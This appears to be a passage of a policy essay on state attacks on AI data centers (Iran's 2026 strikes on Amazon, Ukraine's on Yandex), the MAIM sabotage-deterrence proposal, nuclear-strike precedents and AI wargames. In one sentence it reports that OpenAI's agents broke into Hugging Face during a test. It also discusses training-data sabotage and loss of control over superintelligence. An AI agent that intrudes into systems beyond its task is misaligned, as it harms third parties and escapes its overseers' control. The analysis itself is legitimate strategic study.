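Iran very probably meant to hit the two sites in the UAE. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, notes that Iran had been hitting other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely, and that its drones can easily hit something as large as a data center. Stray drones are also unlikely to explain two direct hits on the same morning, because the sites belonged to separate parts of Amazon's network, which the company keeps well apart.

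The evidence about Bahrain is less clear. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency claimed the Bahrain site was a deliberate target. But Amazon said a drone had landed near the site, and Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* leaves open whether the drone narrowly missed the data center or was heading for something else.

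Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard, the force behind the attacks, wanted "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's military and intelligence work, though it is unclear how bombing them would do that. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Guard also said it chose Bahrain because Amazon ran American military work there. Amazon declined to comment, and nobody has shown publicly that any military was using the damaged sites.

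RUSI suggests, more plausibly, that the attacks may have been meant to scare investors away from Gulf states allied with the United States, hurt the technology companies that drive the American stock market, and make ordinary people feel the war's effects. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) similarly describes a strategy of responding to military strength by inflicting economic pain.

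The drones took two of Amazon's three groups of data centers in the UAE offline, interrupting several large banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing app. The disruption seemed limited and local at first, according to the Associated Press' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), but it lasted much longer than expected. In September Amazon still could not restore service in Bahrain or in parts of the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In Bahrain, Amazon had no way left to recover data that customers had not already moved.

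On 11 March, the day of a reported strike on a data center in Iran, the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed dozens of American companies' sites in the region as suitable targets, according to The Intercept. A second Amazon site in Bahrain was damaged in April, and an attack about a month after the first attacks damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. On 21 July the Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. Nobody confirmed the claim at the time, but satellite images later supported it, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted* (2026).

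### Retaliation in a war already under way

Iran was fighting a war, not trying to stop anyone from developing AI. Its state media call the attacks retaliation, as in Press TV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026). The Guard presented its July attack as a response to an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The sites it hit in March mostly ran everyday services such as banking, and there is no public sign that anyone was training an advanced model there.

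Some of Iran's threats come closer to targeting AI itself. In April it threatened to annihilate Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI data center backed by OpenAI. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that were helping to attack Iran. If investors complied, AI construction in the Gulf would slow. But the warning did not apply to companies that stayed out of the war, however powerful their models were. A government trying to prevent superintelligence would have to attack the project whether or not it was helping an army.

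Nobody outside Iran knows who gave the order in March. American and Israeli attacks had struck senior leaders the day before, and RUSI says either the surviving leadership or a more junior commander acting independently could have made the decision. RUSI considers the question largely irrelevant to the strategy behind the strikes, but it is essential to research on leaders. If a local commander picked the targets, the traits of Iran's rulers explain his choice only indirectly, through the freedom they had given him. So although the March attacks have a clear date, they fail the test that one known person could have stopped them.

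These strikes would also be hard to classify in the data on who starts conflicts. Just Security argues that Iran's bombardment began new armed conflicts with the UAE and Bahrain, regardless of who was in the right in its war with the United States and Israel. A researcher who accepted this argument might record Iran as the initiator against the UAE, while another might treat the whole episode as one war that Iran did not start.

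### Ukraine's attacks on Russian data centers

In October 2026 Ukraine did far more damage to a country's AI industry than Iran had. On 8 October its drones hit a data center in Sasovo that houses two of the three supercomputers of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Within three days they also hit Yandex sites in Kaluga and Vladimir. Ukraine then attacked the AI hub of Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and a data center serving the social network VKontakte, according to the Associated Press's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026).

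Most experts told the agency that repairs would take months, if not years. *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (UA.News, 2026) relays an investigation that found all three supercomputers had shut down. Yandex cooled its servers with outside air, so soot from the fires got into them and caused short circuits. Sanctions make the damaged Nvidia chips hard to replace. UA.News is a Ukrainian outlet and has a reason to overstate the damage, but *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (The Moscow Times, 2026) also says the attacks added to existing shortages of chips and electricity.

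The attacks had much the same effect as a preventive strike, and KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes them as appearing to target Russia's plans for AI. But President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, as quoted in UNN's *They struck our data centers, so we responded* (2026). An unnamed official told Politico that Ukraine wanted to show that two could play this game, according to the Romanian channel Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*. The same report says the attacks were meant to disrupt military planning and communications.

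Ukraine's broader campaign supports Zelensky's account. Ukraine had been attacking oil refineries and retailers' warehouses for months, and *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson 2026) describes the data centers as the latest target in an effort to damage Russia's economy. Russia also wasn't about to overtake the leading AI developers, so Ukraine had no imminent breakthrough to prevent. Still, leaders don't always give their real reasons, and Ukraine may well have welcomed the harm to Russian AI.

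### Deterrence by sabotage

In the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of attacks on data centers could keep rival AI powers in check. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They called their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

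They argue that a state that built superintelligence first might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore have strong reasons to stop the project before it succeeded. They could probably do so, because an AI project depends on researchers whom spies can hack or blackmail, and on huge data centers that need constant power and cooling. If every government knows that its rivals could and would wreck a bid for dominance, none has much to gain from making one.

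Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe several steps a rival could take, from the mildest to the most dangerous:

1. It spies on the project to learn how far it has got.
2. It secretly spoils the work, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data so that the model performs badly.
3. It openly attacks the data centers' cooling systems or power plants with cyberweapons.
4. It bombs the data centers.
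5. It threatens or attacks other things the developing state values, and risks a wider war.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that bombing a rival's data centers would probably be unnecessary because milder steps would be enough. It describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as the situation AI powers are already in, whether or not anyone has chosen it. To make MAIM more stable, the paper recommends that governments agree on what would provoke each step and build data centers far from cities.

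Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND questioned the Cold War comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat to retaliate after an attack, so each side can wait, but MAIM relies on the threat to attack before a rival finishes its AI project. A government that waits too long may lose its chance, which gives a nervous leader a reason to act early.

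A simple calculation shows what such a leader would have to judge. Suppose he thinks there is a chance p that the rival's project will succeed and cause him a loss L. A strike has a chance d of preventing that, and he expects retaliation to cost K. If nothing else matters to him, he strikes when

pdL > K

If p is 0.3, d is 0.8 and L is 100, the strike prevents an expected loss of 24, and the leader orders it if he expects to lose 15 from retaliation. A leader who is half as worried (p = 0.15) expects the strike to prevent a loss of only 12, so he holds back.

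In wartime the enemy is already doing as much damage as it can, so a strike brings less additional harm on the attacker. If that harm, K, falls from 15 to 5, the less worried leader would attack too, even with only a 0.4 chance of success. This may be why every known attack on data centers has come during a war.

#### Can a rival see what is happening?

A large data center is hard to hide, but satellite images don't show what its chips are computing. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether any military used the data centers it attacked, and legal experts told The Intercept that even cloud providers may not know what a given facility supports. An attacker would find it at least as hard to tell whether a data center is being used to train a dangerous model or just to answer customers' questions.

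Defenders of MAIM can reply that spies would look inside the labs instead of at the buildings. If Chinese spies are already inside the leading American labs, as *America's Superintelligence Project* warns, Beijing can see American progress fairly well. That doesn't mean Washington can see as much in China, and deterrence is mutual only if each government can see the other's progress.

#### Does spreading out the computers help?

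A developer could protect itself by dividing its work among many sites, but only if it has computing power to spare. Companies have already trained large models across several data centers. Suppose a strike has an 80% chance of destroying each site, independently of the others. A project spread over three sites that can continue with any one of them has a 51% chance of being stopped, compared with 80% for a project at a single site. If it needs two of the three, the chance rises to about 90%, because losing any two sites stops it.

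Attacks on Amazon and Yandex data centers exceeded the losses each company had prepared for. Amazon designed its UAE network to survive the loss of one of its three groups of data centers, but Iran knocked out two. Yandex had practiced for losing one of its six data centers, but Ukraine hit three in four days.

Future targets will probably be harder to cripple. EnterpriseAM reports that the UAE is considering spreading its planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country. Attacks in one war may therefore make a preventive strike in a later one less effective.

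#### When would a strike be justified?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research on their own and quickly improve themselves. It has no clear starting date, because AI tools take over the research gradually and each increase looks too small to start a war over. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a red line drawn at the recursion would be hard to observe and might come too late. He would rather draw it earlier, at something rivals can verify.

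Vague lines can still deter, because a developer that doesn't know where the line is may stay well away from it. They also leave a lot to the judgment of whoever is in charge. Two leaders could read the same intelligence report and disagree about whether the rival had crossed the line. Greenstein expected personality to matter most in this kind of situation.

#### Would it start a war?

Bombing a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would mean attacking a nuclear power on its own territory. The Modern War Institute expects location alone to protect most American and Chinese data centers from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. Ukraine has struck Russian data centers despite Russia's nuclear weapons, but it was already fighting off a full-scale invasion and had less to lose.

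Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran did not respond with a military attack. But the damage slowed Iran's nuclear program only temporarily. MAIM needs sabotage strong enough to stop a determined rival yet mild enough to avoid war, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

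The proposal gives convincing reasons why governments might sabotage each other's AI projects. Its case that this would bring stability is weaker, because it relies on leaders correctly judging the danger, the effect of an attack and the likely retaliation while under pressure to act before it is too late.

### When states attack nuclear programs

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when governments attack nuclear facilities in countries that do not yet have nuclear weapons. They compared pairs of states year by year from 1941 to 2000. Attacks are very rare, so they also counted cases in which a government seriously considered one.

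Attacks and serious plans to attack were more likely when the two states had already fought each other, when the country with the nuclear program was highly autocratic, or when the two governments' foreign policies were far apart. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that governments strike, or consider it, when they feel especially threatened by the prospect of a particular country getting the bomb.

Counting plans together with attacks adds cases, but governments can consider many attacks that they never come close to ordering. Historians also know more about secret plans in countries that open their archives, so the record probably includes more American plans than Soviet or Chinese ones. Many of the actual attacks also took place in wars that had begun for other reasons. For example, Allied forces attacked Germany's supply of heavy water in occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Iraq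 repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor during the Iran–Iraq War.

The study covers targets without nuclear weapons, and both the United States and China have them. If its results applied anyway, an American strike on China's AI program would be more likely than a Chinese strike on America's, because China is more autocratic. The closest parallel to such a strike is from 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops were clashing on the border and China had been testing nuclear weapons for five years. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never attacked them.

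### Leaders who judged the same threat differently

Fuhrmann and Kreps compare countries, so their study offers little evidence about whether a different leader would have chosen differently. Rachel Whitlark addresses that question in *All Options on the Table* (2021), using archives and case studies. She examines five American presidents and three Israeli prime ministers who faced nuclear programs in China, North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Syria.

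Whitlark argues that leaders arrive in office with beliefs about nuclear weapons that shape their later decisions. Those who think the spread of nuclear weapons is extremely dangerous, and that a particular enemy could not be deterred once it had them, are more willing to attack. Others expect deterrence to work, as it did against the Soviet Union. Whitlark looks for evidence of these beliefs from before the leader took office, which avoids inferring them from the decision they are supposed to explain.

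Her best-known comparison is between John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson. Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be a grave danger. In July 1963 he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Johnson was less alarmed. On 15 September 1964 he and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack and preferred to let China test its bomb, which it did a month later.

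Kennedy and Johnson did differ, but they faced different circumstances, which also weakens the comparison between them on Vietnam. Kennedy explored an attack but never had to order one. Johnson already knew that Moscow would not help, and he was two months from an election in which he was running as the man of peace. Kennedy might also have backed down in 1964. Under the advice Johnson accepted, the United States would still look closely at attacking the nuclear sites if it found itself fighting China for some other reason.

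Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is better evidence that the choice of leader can decide whether a strike happens. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that a nuclear-armed Iraq could bring a second Holocaust. Shimon Peres, the opposition leader, wrote to him a month before the attack to urge him against it. Israel was about to hold an election, and if Begin had lost, Peres would have replaced him. Begin's most likely replacement had therefore opposed the same attack in nearly the same circumstances. Peres might still have changed his mind in office, but few historical cases come closer to showing what another leader would have done.

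The Osirak decision also had a deadline. Begin wanted to strike before the Iraqis loaded the reactor with fuel, because bombing it afterwards could spread radioactive material. AI development has no obvious equivalent, except perhaps the start of an unusually large training run.

In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked George W. Bush to bomb a reactor in Syria. Bush declined because American intelligence had found a reactor but could not confirm a weapons program, and Olmert ordered the attack himself. A fixed taste for risk doesn't easily explain Bush's refusal, since four years earlier he had invaded Iraq over weapons that country turned out not to have. Israel was also much closer to Syria than the United States was, and the reactor threatened it more.

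### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

Trump's decision to bomb Iran's nuclear sites is the most recent large case. Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June 2025. On 19 June the White House said that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join. Two days later he sent seven B-2 bombers, which dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. A submarine also fired missiles at a third site, Isfahan.

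Earlier presidents had declined similar chances. Bush turned down an Israeli request for help with an attack in 2008, Barack Obama negotiated limits on Iran's nuclear program instead, and Joe Biden said in October 2024 that he would not support an Israeli strike on nuclear sites. That record suggests that Trump's own judgment mattered. But by June 2025 Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defenses and badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah, so Trump could expect less retaliation than Bush or Obama could. A president with Biden's beliefs might also have viewed a strike differently under those conditions.

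The results show how hard it is to destroy a program by bombing. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. International inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Iran may have moved before the strikes. The strikes also did not settle the dispute, and eight months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

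Bombing can encourage a weapons program. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the Iraqi reactor Israel destroyed was poorly suited to making bomb material, and that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret weapons program. A strike on AI data centers could have the same effect if it convinced the rival's leaders that AI was important enough to fight a war over.

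### Nearly having the bomb

MAIM is most relevant when a rival is close to a dangerous capability but doesn't have it yet. Fuhrmann studies the nuclear version of this situation in *Influence Without Arms* (2024). A state that could build a bomb quickly may deter its enemies without having one, because an attack might drive it to build one. But the same ability can provoke a preventive strike, and Fuhrmann argues that such states are safer when they show restraint.

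Some leaders find it harder than others to convince rivals of their restraint. If a democratic government breaks a promise not to build a bomb, legislators, courts and journalists may expose or punish it. Nobody can reliably hold a personalist dictator to his word. That may be one reason highly autocratic states attracted more attacks and plans for attacks in Fuhrmann and Kreps's data. Way and Weeks found that personalist dictators are also more likely to seek the bomb, which gives their rivals a further reason to worry.

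These results concern which governments get attacked, and the attackers have often been democracies. The best-known strikes on nuclear sites outside active fighting are Israel's in 1981, 2007 and June 2025, all ordered by elected prime ministers. Someone who relied on the finding that personalist dictators start the most disputes would have expected the attackers to be dictatorships. Three strikes by one country are too few to overturn that finding, and they may reflect Israel's situation more than its democracy. But they suggest that a preventive strike depends heavily on how threatened a leader feels and how powerful the country's air force is.

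Senior officials can restrain an elected leader who wants to attack. Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to strike Iran's nuclear sites around 2010 to 2012, but the military chief and several ministers would not support it, according to Ehud Barak, his defense minister at the time. Netanyahu ordered an attack in 2025, after Iran's defenses had weakened and other people had taken those posts.

### Which findings carry over to AI

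Nuclear programs and AI development differ most in what an attacker can find and destroy.

| | Nuclear programs | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can see | Reactors and some enrichment plants | Data centers, but not what they are computing |
| How hard the sites are to damage | Very hard if deep underground | Easy, even with small drones |
| What survives a strike | Knowledge and any hidden uranium | Researchers, copied models and other data centers |
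| Likely retaliation | Usually from a state without nuclear weapons | From a nuclear power, if the target is the United States or China |

Data centers are much easier to damage than a buried nuclear site like Fordow. Iran built Fordow inside a mountain, and Trump needed some of the largest conventional bombs ever made to reach it. A drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting harm to a data center, according to the Associated Press. An attacker may not have to hit the servers, because disabling some of the cooling equipment can take a site offline.

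Destroying a data center would not destroy a model if the developer kept copies elsewhere, much as Ukraine limited the damage from Russian attacks by storing important data in allied countries. A strike would work best against a training run that needed one enormous site, and worst against a finished model. It would also do more lasting harm to a country that could not easily buy new chips, such as Russia or, because of American export controls, China.

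The effects estimated from nuclear cases therefore transfer poorly to data centers. They come from cases where the targets had a few visible sites and could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Even Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding about earlier conflict is hard to apply to the United States and China, whose last major war with each other ended in 1953.

Whitlark's finding about beliefs should transfer better because it doesn't depend on the type of target. Beliefs could matter more for AI. By 1964 leaders knew what an atomic bomb did and disagreed mainly about how China would behave once it had one. Leaders now disagree about whether superintelligence is possible soon, whether anyone could control it, and what a rival would do with it. A president who regards AI as a valuable industry has no reason to bomb a rival's data center, while one who expects AI to end his country's independence might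 accept a serious risk of war. Those two presidents would choose very different values of p in the earlier calculation.

Evidence about beliefs is also easier to get before the decision. Leaders write books and give speeches about AI, but usually say much less about how much risk they would accept in a crisis. Public statements can still mislead, since a leader may exaggerate the danger to deter a rival or play it down to protect his own companies.

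Leaders are harder to hold accountable for sabotage than for bombing. Everyone would know about a bombing within hours, and voters or colleagues could punish the leader who ordered it. A leader who secretly ruins a rival's training run may never have to admit it. Even the rival may think its engineers made a mistake, and the people who could remove the leader might not know what he did. If MAIM works as its inventors expect, leaders will make most of these decisions in secret, where their colleagues and voters have the least power to restrain them.

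## What the six cases share and where they differ

Of the six decisions, a preventive strike on a data center would most resemble a decision for war, because bombing another country is an act of war. The table applies the six tests to each decision. No government has acknowledged a preventive strike on AI, so the last row relies on attacks on nuclear sites.

| Decision | Has a date | One person in control | Another leader might differ | Danger known | Hard to reverse | Decider escapes the cost |
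|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb | Yes: 31 January 1950 | Yes: Truman gave the order | Partly: advisers split, but Dewey would probably have agreed | Yes: written warnings | Partly: only a feasibility study, but publicly announced | Yes: harm spread over decades |
| Trump launches Genesis | Yes: 24 November 2025 | Yes: Trump signed it | Partly: some work was already planned | No: no sign of a catastrophic risk | No: easy to cancel | Yes: taxpayers bear the loss |
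| Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk | Yes: 27 February 2026 | Yes: Hegseth gave the order | Yes: he could have changed suppliers | No: no known catastrophic risk | No: courts can undo it | Yes: the harm fell on others |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Yes: from 3 September 2026 | Partly: the board could reverse approval | Partly: on timing more than outcome | Yes: OpenAI rated it Critical | Partly: access can end, attacks cannot be undone | Yes: outsiders bear most of the harm |
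| Trump refuses to sign the review order | Yes: 21 May 2026 | Yes: only Trump could sign | Yes: Harris would probably have been stricter | Partly: officials feared new hacking abilities | No: he signed 12 days later | Partly: blame is hard to assign, but voters care |
| A leader bombs a rival's data center | Yes: the day of the order | Yes: the leader gives the order | Yes: Peres opposed Begin's strike | Yes: retaliation is foreseeable | Yes: it may start a war | Partly: bombing is public |

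Known danger and reversibility deserve the most weight, because research on war is useful here mainly when a reckless leader could do lasting harm. Simply counting the tests each case passes would wrongly equate Truman's order, which concerned a weapon that could destroy cities, with Hegseth's designation, which kept a software supplier out of defense contracts, since each passes four.

### Scores that are open to dispute

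Whether another president would have chosen differently in 1950 depends on whether a delay counts as a different choice. Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow first, but they would have built the bomb if that failed. If only the final outcome counts, another president would probably have made the same choice as Truman. The fact that the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France all built hydrogen bombs too supports this. But their leaders were partly responding to Truman's choice, so their decisions are not independent evidence about what he could have done.

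The case for delay is stronger for Astra than for the hydrogen bomb, because a developer can use the time to improve a model's safeguards, while waiting would not have made the bomb any safer. Anthropic, for example, doubled the number of people working on safeguards before it released Fable 5.

Hegseth's designation is harder to reverse than a "No" suggests. Courts disagreed about it, and Anthropic was still shut out of defense contracts nine months later. But the low score is reasonable because the lasting damage was mostly commercial.

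Trump's refusal to sign in May passes the test of whether another leader would have chosen differently, but partly on a guess about what Harris would have done. Trump signed a similar text in June, which is firmer evidence that the decision could have gone the other way. That suggests his advisers mattered, but not that a different leader was needed. It is also debatable whether he could escape the political consequences. He could not run again, but his party could lose votes, and Fortune (2026) reported that Republican strategists were watching polls that showed growing unease about AI among his supporters.

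Control is the strike's lowest score, because senior officials kept Netanyahu from attacking Iran around 2010 to 2012. Iran's attack on Amazon's data centers would score even lower on control, because a local commander may have chosen the targets.

### Who decided, and how much depended on them

Heads of state or government made three of these decisions, and a head of state or government would also order the strike. OpenAI's release was the only decision made by company executives, and Hegseth is an appointed official whom Trump could dismiss. The statistics on who starts conflicts cover heads of state or government, such as Truman and Trump, and measure whether they threaten or use force, so the strike is the only case that fits both the leaders covered and the outcome measured.

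In a strike, most of the risk also depends on the leader's choice, because no bombs fall if the leader refuses. Only part of the risk from Astra depended on the decision to release it. Refusing would have prevented strangers from misusing the model, but OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July, during a test and before any release. Truman ratified research that had begun during the Second World War and added a commitment that was hard to withdraw. Trump's Genesis order ratified even more, since Argonne's partners had announced its largest planned machine four weeks earlier.

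A decision can depend heavily on one person without being very dangerous. Hegseth's designation and Trump's refusal to sign were real choices rather than approvals of something already under way, but they carried little catastrophic risk because the first changed a supplier and the second delayed a voluntary process.

Weak accountability could operate in most of the six cases:

- **Hydrogen bomb.** Congress was more likely to punish Truman for refusing than for approving, so accountability encouraged the risky choice, if building the bomb was the risky choice. Selection is a poor explanation because Truman first became president when Roosevelt died.
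- **Genesis.** Neither explanation has much to do, since Trump was not accepting a known chance of disaster.
- **Anthropic designation.** Both could apply. Trump chose Hegseth, perhaps partly for his readiness to confront opponents, and had given him political cover by announcing a ban first.
- **Astra.** Both could apply here too. Investors may favor overconfident founders, and OpenAI's board had learned in 2023 how hard it was to remove Altman.
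- **Review order.** Trump's second term weakened accountability to voters. Elections may also have selected for his dislike of regulation, which many of his supporters shared on other subjects but not on AI testing.
- **Data center strike.** Begin had led an armed underground against British rule, so he fits the finding about former rebels. He also faced an election within weeks of bombing Osirak, so weak accountability explains his choice less well. It would explain secret sabotage better.

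### Why dramatic decisions mislead

All six decisions have a date, and in most of them a known person was in charge. This is weak evidence about AI development in general, because choices without those features rarely attract attention. A list of memorable decisions will therefore make leaders look more important than they are.

Suppose that people in AI companies and governments make 1,000 important decisions, and that in 100 of them a different leader would have chosen differently. Those 100 tend to involve public arguments, so reporters cover 80 of them but only 90 of the other 900. Anyone who studied the 170 reported decisions would conclude that the leader mattered in 47% of cases, when the true figure is 10%.

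A fair test must include leaders who faced the same choice and declined. For strikes, these include Johnson, who rejected an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites in 1964, and Bush, who refused to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007. For releases, they include the executives who withheld Mythos Preview and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. For a national project, the obvious comparison is with Biden and Trump, neither of whom launched one after the US-China Commission called for a race to AGI in November 2024. Refusals are harder to find than actions because a leader who turns down a secret proposal usually leaves no public record.

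It also needs decisions that never reached a leader, such as the one to build India's reactor in 1969. AI companies also do many tests and training runs that their chief executives probably never see. If most serious accidents come from work like that, choosing a more careful leader would prevent few of them unless the leader also changed how the whole organization worked.

Researchers could reduce the bias by deciding which choices count before looking at the outcomes. For instance, they might include every model that a company gives the highest danger rating in its own safety framework, whether or not the company releases it. This rule is still flawed, because a careful executive may give that rating more readily than a reckless one.

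### How many decisions a test would need

Suppose researchers had such a list and could divide the leaders into a cautious group and a risk-accepting group. The cautious leaders choose the risky option 10% of the time (p₁ = 0.1) and the others choose it 20% of the time (p₂ = 0.2). The number of decisions needed in each group is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

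Here p̄ is the average of the two rates, 0.15. The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The numerator is about 1.99 and the denominator is 0.01, so each group needs about 199 decisions, or 398 in all.

Far fewer cases than that exist. With ten decisions in each group, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, would detect only a difference that was already fairly obvious. If none of the cautious leaders chose the risky option, the difference would be significant if five of the others did, but not if only four did.

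The effects in research on war are also smaller than the one in this example. Detecting Williams's gap between the most dovish and most hawkish leaders, about 3% against 6% a year, would take about 750 leader-years in each group. Detecting the effect of a more ordinary change of leader, from 3.2% to 4.1% a year, would take about 6,800 leader-years in each group.

These figures are correct only if every decision is independent, but one executive may approve several releases. If each leader makes five decisions, and any two by the same leader have a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 1.8 times as many decisions, or about 358 by 72 leaders. Researchers could get closer to that total by counting every routine model release, but most of those would involve no known danger of catastrophe.

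### What simulations add

In role-playing games, people can make decisions that no one has yet made in reality. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies in a race to build radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

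Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses two policies and divides up its research effort without knowing what the others are doing. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. Most of a game therefore consists of ordinary investment, and the largest decisions tend to come near the end:

- **Takeovers.** Chinese government players and their national company often acted as one team from the start, and later made the arrangement formal. American players usually settled for a partnership, in which the company often kept control over deployment. They very rarely used the Defense Production Act.
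- **Attacks.** In quite a few games, the side that was behind learned that its rival was about to deploy the most advanced AI and attacked to stop it. Many of these attacks were cyber operations, but in a few games players used nuclear weapons.
- **Deployment.** Companies talked a lot about safety and then cut corners as they neared the finish. No team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of an immediate safety concern, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

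The deployment result is the most relevant to whether leaders matter. If every team goes ahead, it makes no difference who is playing, much as Dyson argued that leaders become interchangeable when the room is on fire. But the game may have created this result, because a team that waits near the end has few turns left to benefit. The real executives who held back Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 over safety in 2026 did not face that limit, since they could expect to release another model later. Some Intelligence Rising players also paused development earlier in the game, and those games often ended better.

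Some findings partly reflect the rules. When American players tried to nationalize a company, facilitators made them pass extra checks that represented opposition in Congress or a lawsuit. The finding that nationalization is harder in the United States therefore reflects the designers' view of American politics more than it reflects how presidents behave.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled out reports for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. Most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to, and every conference game took place in the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common. Players came mostly from Europe and the United States and were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders.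 Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president from one party to playing a president from the other.

Players also don't face the risk that rulers do of losing their careers and sometimes their lives. Teams usually had two or three members, so a small group made many of the decisions, rather than a single leader. The facilitators noticed that players with technical backgrounds focused more on research breakthroughs, but didn't randomly assign people with different attitudes to risk to the same role. The games are useful for finding ways a crisis could develop, but they provide little evidence about how often real leaders would choose each option.

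More experienced players are not necessarily more cautious. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator said this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

### Newer exercises

RAND has produced better evidence about beliefs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of an exercise in which participants advise an American president. They learn first that China has started a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claims to have reached AGI and wants government support. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing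 the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

That pattern agrees with Whitlark's finding about leaders' beliefs. It is weaker evidence than hers because hers dates from before the leaders took office, while these participants may have chosen a policy first and then found reasons for it. They also gave advice instead of orders. Rich Girven of RAND says the wider series had reached 52 runs of nine scenarios and that its goal was "not prediction but preparedness."

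Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran three exercises with serving officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each, 15 to 20 senior policymakers played cabinet members. These participants are much closer to the people who would make these decisions, but the exercises dealt with safety and misuse, not strikes or state takeovers.

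Participants in all these exercises have to accept that the AI in the scenario is real, but actual leaders might not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers with no experience of such systems may dismiss the danger as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. Destroying a rival's program also might not be feasible. Simulations may therefore exaggerate how often leaders would consider a strike.

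Language models could make up for the small number of cases, but researchers would first have to show that the models' choices match those of people in the same position. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used models as players in simulated nuclear crises and points out that they can play thousands of games. However, repeated games with one model are not a sample of different leaders. A model also has never fought its way into office and cannot lose it, so selection and accountability don't apply to it as they do to a ruler.

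### Survey experiments

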